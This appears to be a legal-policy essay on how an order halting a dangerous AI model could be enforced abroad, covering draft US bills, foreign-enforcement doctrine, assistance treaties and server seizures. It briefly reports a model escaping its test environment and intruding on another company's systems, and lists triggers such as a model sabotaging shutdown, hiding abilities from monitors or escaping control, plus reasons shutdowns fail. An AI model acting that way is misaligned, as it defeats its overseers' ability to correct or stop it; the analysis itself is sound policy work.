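# Enforcing an AI halt order across borders with the help of allies

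## What an AI halt order is and why it stops at the border

An AI halt order is a binding government order to suspend the training, internal use or deployment of a named AI model. Regulators have long had comparable powers over aircraft, medicines and banks, but the idea is recent for AI, and much of the law on it still consists of proposals, several of them American. The developers of the largest models seldom work in only one country. A company with its head office in California may employ engineers in London, rent data centres in the Netherlands and keep copies of a model in both places, but American officials have no authority to enter its buildings in either place. To stop the work there, the state that made the order (the issuing state) needs help from the state where the staff and machines are (the receiving state).

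Public debate often confuses a halt order with a "kill switch", the technical means of carrying it out. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a kill switch as a system for rapidly shutting down a process that people believe is contributing to harm. Engineers can build one into a chip, a whole data centre, the network or the software through which users reach the model. Each switch has an "intervention owner", the party with technical control over it. That party need not be the developer, so an order can go to a company that no longer controls the switch.

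### Two drafts of the power

Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, is the fuller of two draft powers in Congress. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The Secretary would first have to find that the activity presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

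The definitions behind that phrase specify how large the harm must be, but not how soon it must be expected. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Such a risk is imminent when it is "present or impending", but the definition doesn't explain "impending". A British or Dutch official who received a request for help would therefore have to accept the Secretary's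 judgement that the risk was impending or reassess the evidence.

The Secretary can first issue a provisional order based only on a preliminary determination and, if the danger leaves no time, without warning the developer. The order takes effect when served and lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and reach a decision. The order ends seven days after that decision, so a developer who requests a hearing immediately can have it end by about day 37. To keep the halt in place, the Secretary must issue a final order before the provisional one ends. A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis and lasts 90 days. It can be renewed for up to 90 days at a time, each time with a new finding based on current facts. Courts may not review a provisional order until a final order follows, except on constitutional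 claims. A final order can be challenged in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., but filing suit does not suspend it. These short terms protect the developer, but an order could expire before a foreign court has finished considering it.

The order binds the developer, its affiliates, successors and assigns, and anyone else who, "with actual notice of the order", acts in concert with them in the forbidden work. The bill's definition of an affiliate covers companies linked through an intermediary but, read literally, leaves out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. The clause on acting in concert would probably cover such a subsidiary anyway, provided it knew of the order. Unless the Secretary provides otherwise, the halt also applies to versions of the model that have been fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model, and to new models trained in substantial part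 on its outputs.

Anyone bound by the order who violates it faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. A wilful violation is also a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison. Section 8 contains nothing about foreign territory. The people it binds may live anywhere, but every sanction in it requires an American court.

A second bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, but only after the Secretary determines that a "covered incident" has occurred: a model sabotaged a lawful shutdown instruction, hid its abilities or actions from a monitoring system, escaped control, or through unintended conduct killed at least ten people or did at least $100 million of economic damage. The Secretary could not use the power against a model that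 looks dangerous but has done none of these things, although the sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm".

Incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" do not count either. It is unclear whether this exemption covers an episode the sponsors cite in support of the bill. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so one could argue that the exemption ended when the model got out, but a court might have to decide.

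The AI Kill Switch Act lists orders to stop running the model, cut off users or suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down. It does not list an order to stop training, though the Secretary may order other action "proportionate" to the incident. The company has 48 hours to petition for reconsideration, and the petition does not suspend the order. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the petition is treated as refused. The order has no expiry date. A company that defies it faces penalties of up to $20 million a day, twice the daily maximum in the other bill, but only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The bill creates no crime. It allows investigations outside the United States, "consistent with applicable law", which in practice would include the law of the country where the investigators wanted to work.

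### Where the proposals stand

Congress has enacted neither bill. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act with five cosponsors on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same day. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act in September as still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, found that the Senate had got no further. Feldgoise and colleagues still listed the AI Kill Switch Act as a proposal on 12 November. The wording of section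 8 may still change. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post of 23 November, mentions an updated FRONTIER Act with penalties for near misses and a new Office of AI Security.

Two more proposals appeared in November. On the 19th, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a SAFE AI Act, but not yet the bill text. Their announcement, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promises "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". A day earlier, California had published recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and require companies to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models. The same document, the Governor of California's *Governor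 Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), includes a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) adds that the state has in mind several layers of intervention, not a single switch. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January. Bureau of AI objects that "emergency" and "serious and immediate danger" are standards of judgment, and that the published summaries do not specify what evidence would meet them.

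A Californian order would be even harder to enforce abroad, because only the federal government can make requests under American treaties. The state would have to ask Washington to ask London, and when Newsom published his plan, he attacked Washington for leaving AI companies to police themselves.

The federal government has ordered AI models shut down even without a statute written for that purpose. In June 2026 the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law", in the words of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, to shut down two of Anthropic's Claude models. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, section 8 would become the only means by which any federal official, including the President, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so officials could no longer use export law for that purpose.

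### The *Lotus* rule

International lawyers distinguish a state's power to make rules from its power to compel people to obey them, which they call enforcement jurisdiction. The standard authority on the limits of enforcement jurisdiction is the *Lotus* case. In August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* struck a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested the French officer of the watch, and a Turkish court convicted him. France objected that Turkey had no jurisdiction over what a Frenchman had done on a French ship. The two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. In 1927 the court ruled for Turkey on its president's casting vote.

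The judges held that a state, unless some rule permits it, "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State". Within its own territory, however, a state could apply its law to conduct elsewhere unless a rule forbade it, and Turkey had met that condition by waiting until the officer came ashore. Lawyers have argued about that freedom ever since, and later treaties reversed the result for collisions at sea. The bar on acting in another state's territory remains much more widely accepted.

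Congress can forbid an American developer's London staff to continue training a model. An American court can seize the company's money in New York, or jail an engineer who defied the halt order and later flies to Washington. But American marshals may not switch off a server in London unless the British government agrees. The threat of penalties in the United States will often be enough for a company with most of its customers and money there, but it will have much less effect on people with little to lose there.

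Even within its own borders, a government can be slow to force a shutdown. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state authorities in the US could lawfully cut the electricity to an out-of-control AI system quickly. They argue that if the companies will not act voluntarily, the realistic option is to go to court. They describe six escalating responses, from monitoring to disconnection from the grid, and explain why each might fail. Shutdown by the developer fails when copies already run on machines that the developer does not control. Cutting the power fails when on-site generators take over or when the system reaches computers outside US jurisdiction. International coordination is outside the paper's scope.

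### Four routes and three measures

The *Lotus* rule has its own way out, since the bar falls away where the other state consents. An ally can help in four ways:

- Recognition: its courts or regulators treat the American order as legally effective at home, without a new decision on the merits.
- Legal assistance: its police and prosecutors, at American request, gather evidence, search premises or freeze assets for a criminal case.
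- Extradition: it arrests people whom American prosecutors have charged and sends them to the United States for trial.
- A matching order: its own authorities order the same halt under their own law, as the European Union and the United Kingdom might do with powers they already hold.

The choice between the two House bills matters here because extradition requires a crime, and formal legal assistance usually does too. Only the FRONTIER Act creates one. The AI Kill Switch Act sets larger fines, but American prosecutors could not base a request on a breach of it alone.

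These different routes can be compared on speed, reliability and leakage. Speed is the time from service of the order until the forbidden work stops in the receiving state. Reliability is the likelihood that the receiving state will act when asked and that its action will survive a challenge in its own courts. Leakage is the share of the forbidden work that continues through states or firms that the action does not cover. A route can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, an ally might close a data centre within hours while the staff move the model to a country that nobody has asked to enforce the order.

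### A Friday order

Suppose Congress has passed section 8 as it stood in July, and the Secretary of Commerce serves a provisional order on a developer at 17:00 on a Friday. The developer is partway through a training run that has half its computing power in Virginia and a quarter each in the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. The Virginia site shuts down that evening. The staff at the other two sites have read the order, but they have a full copy of the model, saved a few hours earlier, and they continue training from it on the machines they have. Head office could cut off their pay and passwords, but suppose it will not, or that they can manage without them.

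The case is easy under American law because the staff abroad have actual notice and are acting in concert with the developer. They are breaking the order, probably criminally, and the penalties grow daily. Measured by computing power, leakage is one half. A British halt would cut it to a quarter, and adding a Dutch halt would cut it to zero, at least on paper. The copy is harder to deal with because, as Colgan and colleagues point out, running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so the sites that could run it are smaller, more numerous and harder to see.

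The order arrives in Virginia on Friday, when it is 22:00 in London and 23:00 in Amsterdam. Ordinary office hours resume in both cities on Monday morning, some 59 hours later in London. After one day it is Saturday evening, and any help has to come from officials on call. After one month the provisional order has about two weeks left to run. To keep the halt in force for a year, the Secretary has to make at least four written findings of imminent catastrophic risk, one for the final order and one for each renewal, about a model that the staff abroad may have finished training months before.

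## Why courts do not enforce foreign regulatory orders

English courts do not enforce the penal, revenue or other public laws of a foreign state. Courts in most countries follow some version of this public-law rule, which its critics call the "public law taboo". On the Friday evening of the example, American government lawyers could ask the High Court in London for an injunction against the staff who are still training the model. The court keeps a judge on call at nights and weekends who can grant an injunction within hours. However good their evidence of danger, the lawyers would probably lose because of the public-law rule.

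The UK Supreme Court recently set out the rule in full in *Skatteforvaltningen v Solo Capital Partners LLP* (2023). The rule bars direct enforcement, where a foreign state seeks money, property or some other remedy based on its own public law. It also bars indirect enforcement, where the state sues on another ground but aims to give that law effect abroad. A court may still take account of a foreign law relevant to a dispute. An English judge could therefore accept that the London staff are breaking American law and still refuse to order them to stop.

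### How the rule grew

The oldest part of the rule concerns punishment. In *Huntington v Attrill* (1892), a creditor of a New York company held a New York judgment against one of its directors, who had signed a false statement about the company's capital. A state statute made directors who did this personally liable for the company's debts. When the creditor tried to collect in Maryland and Ontario, the director argued that the statute was a penal law, which no outside court would enforce. The dispute reached both the US Supreme Court and the Privy Council in London, which was then Canada's final court of appeal, and the creditor won in both. The judges held that a law is penal if it punishes an offence against the public in a case brought by the state, whereas this one compensated a private person for a loss. They reasoned that courts do not enforce foreign penal laws because only the country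 where a crime takes place may punish it.

In *Government of India v Taylor* (1955), the House of Lords rejected India's claim for income tax in the liquidation of a British-registered company that had traded in India. Lord Keith explained that a state suing abroad for its taxes is asserting sovereign authority in someone else's territory, and also that it would be embarrassing for a court to have to decide whether a foreign state's tax was acceptable. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court preferred the first explanation, observing that English judges now often have to criticise foreign governments, for instance in asylum and extradition cases. On the first explanation, the rule follows from *Lotus*, because an English court should not compel someone in London on behalf of American officials who may not do so themselves.

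Unlike those claimants, the British government wanted a court to stop someone from doing something in *Attorney-General (UK) v Heinemann*, the *Spycatcher* case. Peter Wright, a former officer of the security service MI5, had written his memoirs, and according to a case report on Lexploria, the government sued in New South Wales in September 1985 to prevent their publication. It relied on private law, arguing that Wright owed it a duty of confidence. In 1988 the High Court of Australia refused, even though Britain and Australia were close allies. The majority looked past the form of the claim, found that Britain was trying to protect its national security, and held that Australian courts would not enforce the "governmental interests" of a foreign state.

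The English Court of Appeal reached a similar result in *Mbasogo v Logo* (2006). After a failed coup plot in 2004, Equatorial Guinea and its president sued the alleged plotters in England for conspiracy, relying on ordinary English torts rather than a foreign statute. The court rejected the claims because the losses came from decisions the claimants had taken to protect the state and its citizens, and defending a state is a basic function of government.

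Iran did better the following year in *Government of the Islamic Republic of Iran v The Barakat Galleries Limited* (2007), where it sought the return of eighteen carved jars, bowls and cups, up to 5,000 years old, from a London gallery. Iran alleged that they came from illegal digs in its Jiroft region. The trial judge had ruled against Iran "with some regret", but the Court of Appeal held that the state owned the objects under Iranian law and could sue for its property as any owner may. The court added that it would have allowed the claim even if it had been one to enforce public law, because public policy favoured helping states to recover their heritage.

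### A halt order under these tests

In *Mbasogo*, the judges asked whether the claimant, by suing, was exercising or asserting a sovereign right. A private person cannot order a company to stop training a model because it might kill people, so an American request to enforce the halt order would fail that test. Presenting the claim as a tort would not help, since Equatorial Guinea tried that without success.

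The Secretary of Commerce could not collect the FRONTIER Act's fines in London either. The bill calls them civil penalties, but *Wisconsin v Pelican Insurance Co* (1888) had already applied the penal rule to any money penalty that a state claims for breach of its regulatory statutes. The Court of Appeal also cited *United States v Inkley*, in which an English court refused to enforce a civil judgment that the American government had won for money due on a bond. The bond had guaranteed a defendant's appearance in a criminal case. American courts also refuse to enforce foreign penalties. Clopton's *Judging Foreign States* (2016) describes a 2014 case in which a federal appeals court refused to hand over $6.8 million that Brazil claimed under a Brazilian penal judgment.

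The rule has limits, but a halt order does not easily fall outside it. In the 2023 case, the UK Supreme Court let the Danish tax authority sue over about £1.44 billion that it said fraudsters had obtained as refunds of tax they had never paid, a claim that any victim of fraud could have brought. An Australian court allowed a receiver appointed at the request of the US Federal Trade Commission to pursue the proceeds of a credit card fraud, because the aim was to compensate the people who had lost money. A halt order is meant to protect the public from a future disaster and compensates nobody, so it is much closer to the claims in *Spycatcher* and *Mbasogo*.

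The public-policy argument in *Barakat* is more promising. A judge with credible evidence that a model was about to help kill thousands of people might well extend it, and the UK Supreme Court has left its limits undecided. But the judges in *Barakat* could cite a 1970 UNESCO convention, with more than 100 parties, that commits states to help one another against the illicit trade in antiquities. States have no comparable treaty on stopping dangerous AI models.

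A developer that wanted to obey the order could also sue its own London staff for misusing its confidential files and machines. That claim would enforce the developer's private rights, but the court would check that the developer was not simply a front for the US government. In 1935 an English judge refused to hand the deposed king of Spain's securities to a Spanish bank because the bank was in substance asserting the rights of the Spanish Republic. A company protecting its own model would probably pass that check. In the example, however, the developer's head office will not help.

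These judgments are good evidence of what a court would probably do with an American request and how long the argument might last. In the Danish case, more than two and a half years passed between the first hearing on whether English courts could consider the claims and the final answer, whereas the provisional halt order lasts 45 days. The judgments are a poor guide to what a government would do in an emergency, because British ministers who believed the danger was real could use their own powers or ask Parliament for new ones, and the public-law rule would not stop them.

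### What the treaties leave out

Governments can override the rule by treaty, and many have agreed to collect one another's tax debts. But the main instruments on foreign judgments exclude regulatory orders. The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, under which member states enforce one another's court judgments, covers "civil or commercial matters" and excludes "revenue, customs or administrative matters". It also applies only to a court's decisions on the merits, so it would not cover a provisional halt order, which comes from a cabinet secretary.

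The Brussels I Recast, the regulation under which EU member states enforce one another's judgments, contains the same exclusion and also leaves out a state's liability for acts done in the exercise of state authority. The regulation would not cover an American judgment anyway, but the exclusion shows how little even close partners have agreed to. A French regulator, for example, could not use the regulation to have a Dutch court enforce a French halt order.

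EU law can treat a public authority's claim as a civil matter. In *Sunico*, British tax authorities sued a Danish company for its alleged part in a fraud that had cost them about £40 million in value added tax. The EU's Court of Justice treated the claim as civil because it rested on the law of tort, the company did not itself owe the tax, and the authorities had used no powers that a private claimant would lack. The UK Supreme Court, discussing the case, noted that English law would have barred the same claim. A halt order fails even the more generous European test on all three points, because it rests on a regulatory statute, the developer is itself subject to that statute, and the order uses a power that no private person has.

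### The case against the rule

William Dodge, an American law professor, argued against the public-law rule in *Breaking the Public Law Taboo* (2002) and again in *The Public-Private Distinction in the Conflict of Laws* (2008). He argues that foreign public law is no harder to apply than foreign contract or tort law, which courts apply routinely. Finding a foreign statute unacceptable might offend its government, but he considers refusing to hear any claim under foreign public law hardly less offensive. He also argues that courts have reason to advance a foreign government's interests, because both countries lose if neither helps the other. For example, a company that fixes prices in Canada and keeps its assets in the United States can escape the law of both.

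Hemler (2021), in *Improving Cross-Border Compliance by Applying Foreign Public Law in State-As-Party Cases*, challenges the sovereignty argument. Hemler argues that a court applies foreign law because its own state has told it to, so the command that binds the parties is always domestic. On this view, an English judge who enforced an American rule would be exercising British power, without any loss of British sovereignty.

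Dodge's own analysis provides the best defence of the rule. If American judges enforce Canadian regulations, they cannot be sure that Canadian judges will enforce American ones. Courts can't negotiate for reciprocity, so when they help unconditionally, their government loses something it could have traded. Dodge therefore wants courts to hear private victims who sue under foreign antitrust or securities law, but would keep the rule against enforcement when a foreign government sues as a regulator without a promise of reciprocity. Even if every country adopted his view, the Secretary of Commerce would still need an agreement between governments before going to court in London.

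Clopton is also sceptical of the rule and points out that American courts pass judgment on foreign laws and legal systems all the time, but he would leave broad political questions to the elected branches. Whether a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk looks like such a question, at least when the evidence is secret or disputed. If the halt order were still provisional, an English judge would also be enforcing it before American judges could fully examine it.

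### What a cloud provider could do

A foreign order can still have effects through private contracts. Suppose a quarter of the developer's computing power is in the Netherlands, rented from a cloud provider with an American parent. On Saturday the provider reads the halt order and wants to switch the machines off. The developer's Dutch subsidiary threatens to sue for breach of contract.

The answer depends first on which country's law governs the contract. If the parties chose Californian law, a Dutch court would apply it, including the American federal rules that bind people in California. Hemler treats this use of foreign public law as well established. A provider that knew about the order and kept the machines running would probably be acting in concert with the developer, so performing the contract would be illegal under the law governing it. The provider would then have a strong defence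 for refusing to perform.

Under English law the provider's position is much weaker. The leading case is *Ralli Brothers v Compañía Naviera Sota y Aznar* (1920). English charterers had agreed to pay a Spanish shipowner for carrying jute from Calcutta to Barcelona, with part of the payment due on arrival. Spain then capped freight rates, which made it illegal to pay the full amount in Barcelona. The Court of Appeal held that the charterers did not have to pay the amount above the cap, because an English court will not order someone to do in a foreign country what the law of that country forbids.

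The EU has a similar but more flexible rule in Article 9(3) of the Rome I Regulation, which determines which country's law governs a contract and which Britain kept after leaving the EU. If certain overriding rules of the country of performance make performance unlawful, a court "may" give effect to them after weighing their purpose and the consequences. Both rules depend on the law of the place of performance. The machines are in the Netherlands, and Dutch law does not forbid the work that American law forbids.

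An English judge applied this logic against an American bank in *Libyan Arab Foreign Bank v Bankers Trust* (1987). The US government had frozen Libyan assets, including those at American banks' overseas branches, and the bank refused to pay out Libyan money from London. The judge ordered it to pay because payment was due in London and was lawful there.

The provider has some fallback arguments. If its engineers run the Dutch machines from Virginia, part of the performance takes place in the United States, and a court might excuse that part. In *Nikiforidis* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a court may take other foreign rules into account as facts if its national contract law allows this. A Dutch judge could therefore consider the daily fines that the provider would face for continuing. The simplest solution would be a contract clause allowing the provider to suspend service whenever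 a law that applies to it or its parent requires it.

In practice, an American-owned provider might cut off service before the contract dispute is settled, since damages for breach could well be less than the fines. The developer could then ask a Dutch court to order the provider to resume, as one ordered an American-owned company to perform its contract in the *Sensor* case of 1982. At best, contract law only permits the provider to stop, so a Dutch provider with no American business could carry on. The doctrine is also irrelevant to machines that the developer owns.

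### The receiving state's own order

A matching order avoids the public-law rule because the court enforcing it applies its own country's law. If a British minister ordered the London site to stop under a British statute, and the staff ignored it, the High Court would treat the case as an ordinary domestic one. The American order would be part of the evidence for the minister's decision. It would not matter that the US government had asked for help or that the two orders had the same wording. The Netherlands could do the same under Dutch law, and no court would have to decide whether the Secretary of Commerce had authority in Amsterdam.

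The minister would still need a statutory power that covers the case and would have to decide independently whether to use it. English courts can quash an order that a minister issued simply because someone else told them to. British officials would therefore need enough of the American evidence, perhaps including classified test results, to judge the danger themselves and defend that judgement if the developer went to court. On a Saturday evening, they might have only the Secretary's preliminary determination.

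## What mutual legal assistance treaties can deliver

If British ministers hesitate to issue their own order on that Saturday evening, American prosecutors could turn to criminal law. The United States and Britain have a mutual legal assistance treaty that commits them to help each other in criminal cases, so the public-law rule is no obstacle. In the Friday example, the most useful help would be a search by British police to seize the machines the London staff were using. A treaty request could in principle achieve this, but only as part of a criminal investigation and only if British law allowed the search.

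### From Washington to the server room

The treaty between the United States and the United Kingdom dates from 1994. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Instrument as contemplated by Article 3 (2)* (2009) contains a version updated to fit a later US-EU agreement. That agreement entered into force on 1 February 2010, according to the Department of State's *Mutual Legal Assistance*. Britain's later departure from the EU may affect the clauses that came from the EU agreement, but not the original treaty.

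Even if the London staff are committing a crime under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department can seek British help only through "central authorities", not directly from the Metropolitan Police. Central authorities are the offices that each government designates to send and receive requests. The American one is the Attorney General, who works through the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs. The UK government's current guidelines require a foreign request to go to one of three British central authorities, which for a London data centre would be the Home Office.

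The request must name the authority running the case, summarise the facts and explain what help is needed and why. A request for a search should also describe precisely the place to be searched and the articles to be seized. In urgent cases, American officials can make the request orally and confirm it in writing within ten days, so it could reach London on the Friday night.

The Home Office then reviews the request. It can ask for more information, and it may refuse if the request would harm British sovereignty, security or "other essential interests", or conflict with important public policy. It may also refuse if a previous acquittal or conviction would protect the suspect from trial in Britain, or if it considers the offence political or purely military. Before refusing, it must discuss with the Americans whether it could help under certain conditions. The first ground is broad enough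 to let a minister refuse if they suspected that the halt order was really industrial policy.

If the Home Office agrees, it passes the request to the police or a court. Under the treaty, British courts can issue search warrants and other orders on an American request, but each search must satisfy British law. Britain may refuse a search if its own police could not search "in similar circumstances".

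That condition partly serves the purpose of dual criminality, the requirement that the conduct be a crime in both states. The treaty has no general dual criminality rule, but it applies one to tracing bank accounts. There, the duty to help covers money laundering and terrorism punishable in both countries, plus any other crimes the two governments notify to each other. British legislation is stricter about searches. Under the Crime (International Co-operation) Act 2003, police can get a warrant to search for evidence for a foreign case only if the conduct would be a serious enough offence had it happened in England. Britain has no offence of defying an AI halt order, so the request would probably fail at this step, however urgent it was.

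If there were a matching offence, the police would search the site, seize the items and certify who had held each one and what condition it was in. The Home Office could attach terms to protect third parties, such as a company that had leased the machines to the developer. The Americans would have to return the material as soon as practicable unless Britain told them to keep it.

### Gathering evidence and stopping the work

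Investigators can search for evidence without stopping the training, because they can copy the files they want and leave the machines running. The treaty provision closest to a halt covers freezing, seizing and forfeiting the "instrumentalities of crime", meaning things used to commit an offence. Chips used for a forbidden training run would fit that description. If the US told Britain where the chips were, British authorities would decide under their own law whether to seize them. The two central authorities may also agree on other kinds of help, but a treaty does not by itself give British officials new powers over people in Britain.

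An order under the AI Kill Switch Act would fall almost entirely outside this system, because the bill creates no crime. The 1994 treaty covers only criminal matters. The EU agreement extended it to regulators, but only when they are investigating conduct in order to prosecute it or refer it to prosecutors. An explanatory note to the agreement, reproduced in Likumi.lv's *Agreement on Mutual Legal Assistance*, rules out requests about conduct that carries no criminal sanction or referral under the requesting state's law. The bill's fines do not change that, however large they are. The same limit applies to requests to the Netherlands, because the agreement supplements the treaties between the United States and individual EU members.

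The FRONTIER Act does better, because the Commerce Department could ask for help while it was considering a criminal referral, and the note allows for the case ending in a civil penalty instead. But the help would be for investigating a breach, and at 17:00 on the Friday nobody has broken the order yet. Prosecutors who wanted to prevent a breach in London would have no crime to cite in the request.

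Evidence from London could still help keep the halt in force in the United States. The treaty lets the Americans use it to prevent "an immediate and serious threat" to public security, as well as in the criminal case, so records from the London servers could support the written findings that the Secretary of Commerce needs for a final order and each renewal.

The treaty could also slow the United States down if it acted alone. Where treaty help is available, neither government may enforce a compulsory measure that requires someone in the other country to perform an action until it has followed a consultation procedure. If the talks fail, the government seeking enforcement can go ahead 21 days after written notice of the failure, but no sooner than 60 days after the request for consultations, which is longer than a provisional halt order lasts. This clause probably covers an order to hand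 over the London copy of the model, but not an order that only tells a developer to stop training, since that requires nobody to perform an action.

### How long requests take

The best-known estimate of how long requests take comes from the President's Review Group, which President Obama appointed after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance. The group reported in December 2013 that requests appeared to take about ten months on average, and some considerably longer. These were foreign requests for electronic records held in the United States, whereas an American request about a London data centre would go in the opposite direction. The Office of International Affairs checked each foreign request and forwarded it to the federal prosecutors in the district where the records were held, who reviewed it again and fitted it in among their own cases.

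The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Criminal Division's Process for Incoming Mutual Legal Assistance Requests* (2021) found some improvement. The FBI had been taking 12 to 18 months to do its part, but after it set up a dedicated unit, its average fell to about four months per item of help between December 2016 and May 2020. Pending requests dropped from nearly 6,300 in February 2016 to about 3,800 in May 2018, but then generally rose again. The office considered 120 to 150 cases a manageable load for one lawyer. By April 2021, 27 of the 28 lawyers on the two teams that handled foreign requests had more than that.

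Part of the delay arose because American judges issue search warrants only on probable cause, and many foreign requests did not contain enough facts to show it. One official told the auditors that even sophisticated partners often had to answer at least one further round of questions. American lawyers asking for a British warrant at the weekend could face the same problem, especially if the evidence of danger was classified.

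More recent sources report delays but give no new average. In Bloomberg Tax's *Global Crime Surge Strains Unheralded Justice Department Unit* (2024), former Justice Department lawyers recalled prosecutors' frustration with the pace of requests for evidence abroad, the direction relevant to a halt order. The Department of Justice Criminal Division's *Performance Budget FY 2027 Congressional Submission* says the international office "cannot keep up" with demand and warns of longer response times for foreign and domestic partners. In the *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026), from Europol and Eurojust, the EU's agencies for cooperation between police forces and between prosecutors, European judges and prosecutors said that formal assistance is often so slow that they risk losing evidence.

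An emergency request could take far less than ten months, because these figures describe a queue of mostly ordinary cases, and the Inspector General found that the Americans moved urgent requests up. Officials in London would give top priority to a request about a model that might kill thousands of people, and they might deal with it in a day or two. But extra staff and goodwill cannot make up for the lack of a relevant British offence. If Parliament created one, it would probably also give ministers a power to halt models, and they would then have less need of the treaty.

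### Faster channels for information

Governments have built quicker routes for electronic evidence, which can disappear while a request waits. The Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, has procedures for emergencies, which it defines as significant and imminent risks to someone's life or safety. Many halt orders would meet this definition. In an emergency, a state can ask for stored data through contact points open day and night, without first making a formal assistance request, or it can request faster formal assistance. Europol and Eurojust expected the protocol to take effect in August 2026, but it binds only states that ratify it. The protocol also requires a criminal investigation, and its new emergency channel delivers only data.

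The EU's own rules on electronic evidence, due to apply from the same month, are stricter. An authority in one member state can order a service provider in another to hand over data within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. American prosecutors cannot use these orders, but the rules are evidence that close allies will accept cross-border deadlines of hours, at least for data.

The closest American equivalent is the CLOUD Act of 2018, which allows the United States to make agreements with trusted governments. Under these agreements, investigators in each country can demand communications directly from a provider in the other, without a review by that country's central authority. The Inspector General noted in 2021 that no such agreement was yet in force. The one with Britain took effect in October 2022. The EU still has none, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Digital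 Evidence in Europe* describes a report that urges both sides to restart negotiations. In the Friday example, prosecutors could use the British agreement to obtain the London engineers' messages and prove that they knew about the halt order. The messages might help to convict the engineers later, but the training run would continue in the meantime.

Financial regulators can help one another in civil cases as well as criminal ones. In 2002 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) drew up a memorandum under which well over a hundred regulators now share records and obtain statements for each other. An enhanced version from 2016, which fewer regulators have signed, adds help with freezing assets. The memorandum is not legally binding, and each regulator can use only the powers its own legislature gave it. AI regulators could copy the arrangement to pass each other test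 results and incident reports within hours, and a British minister deciding whether to issue a matching order would need that kind of evidence. The regulators could not use the arrangement to shut down a data centre unless domestic law already let them.

### Seizing servers in several countries at once

Police have nevertheless shut down computers in many countries on the same day. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took control of the worldwide network of several hundred servers behind Emotet, malicious software whose operators sold access to infected computers. In February 2024, a British-led operation against the ransomware gang LockBit took down 34 servers in eight countries. In May 2024, police in Operation Endgame took down or disrupted more than 100 servers in ten countries within three days, targeting programs that criminals use to install other malware.

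Each operation depended on long preparation. Investigators had worked on Emotet for about two years. French authorities brought the LockBit case to Eurojust in April 2022, almost two years before the seizures. By the time they acted, the police in each country knew which machines to take and had the legal authority to take them.

In a joint investigation team, investigators from several countries work together. When they need a search in one of those countries, the members from that country ask their own authorities for it, as in a domestic case, without a formal assistance request. The EU-US agreement provides for such teams with American members. Eurojust also runs coordination centres where officials exchange information in real time during simultaneous operations. According to Agence Europe's *European judicial cooperation Eurojust activity continues to grow in 2025*, Eurojust set up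 16 of these centres in 2025 and supported 412 joint teams, 136 of them new.

The results did not always last. Emotet was back by November 2021, ten months after the seizure. LockBit, which the Justice Department says had attacked more than 2,500 victims in at least 120 countries, opened a new website within a week. However, British police later reported far fewer attacks in the United Kingdom. The police behind Operation Endgame took down about 300 more servers in May 2025 and over 1,000 that November.

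In some respects a halt order would be easier to carry out. Criminal gangs hide their servers, but a large commercial data centre has a known address and draws a lot of power, so the police would not need two years to find it. The developer would also struggle to replace thousands of specialised chips as quickly as LockBit replaced a website. A training run stopped by seizing the chips might therefore stay stopped, although someone might still run a hidden copy of a finished model.

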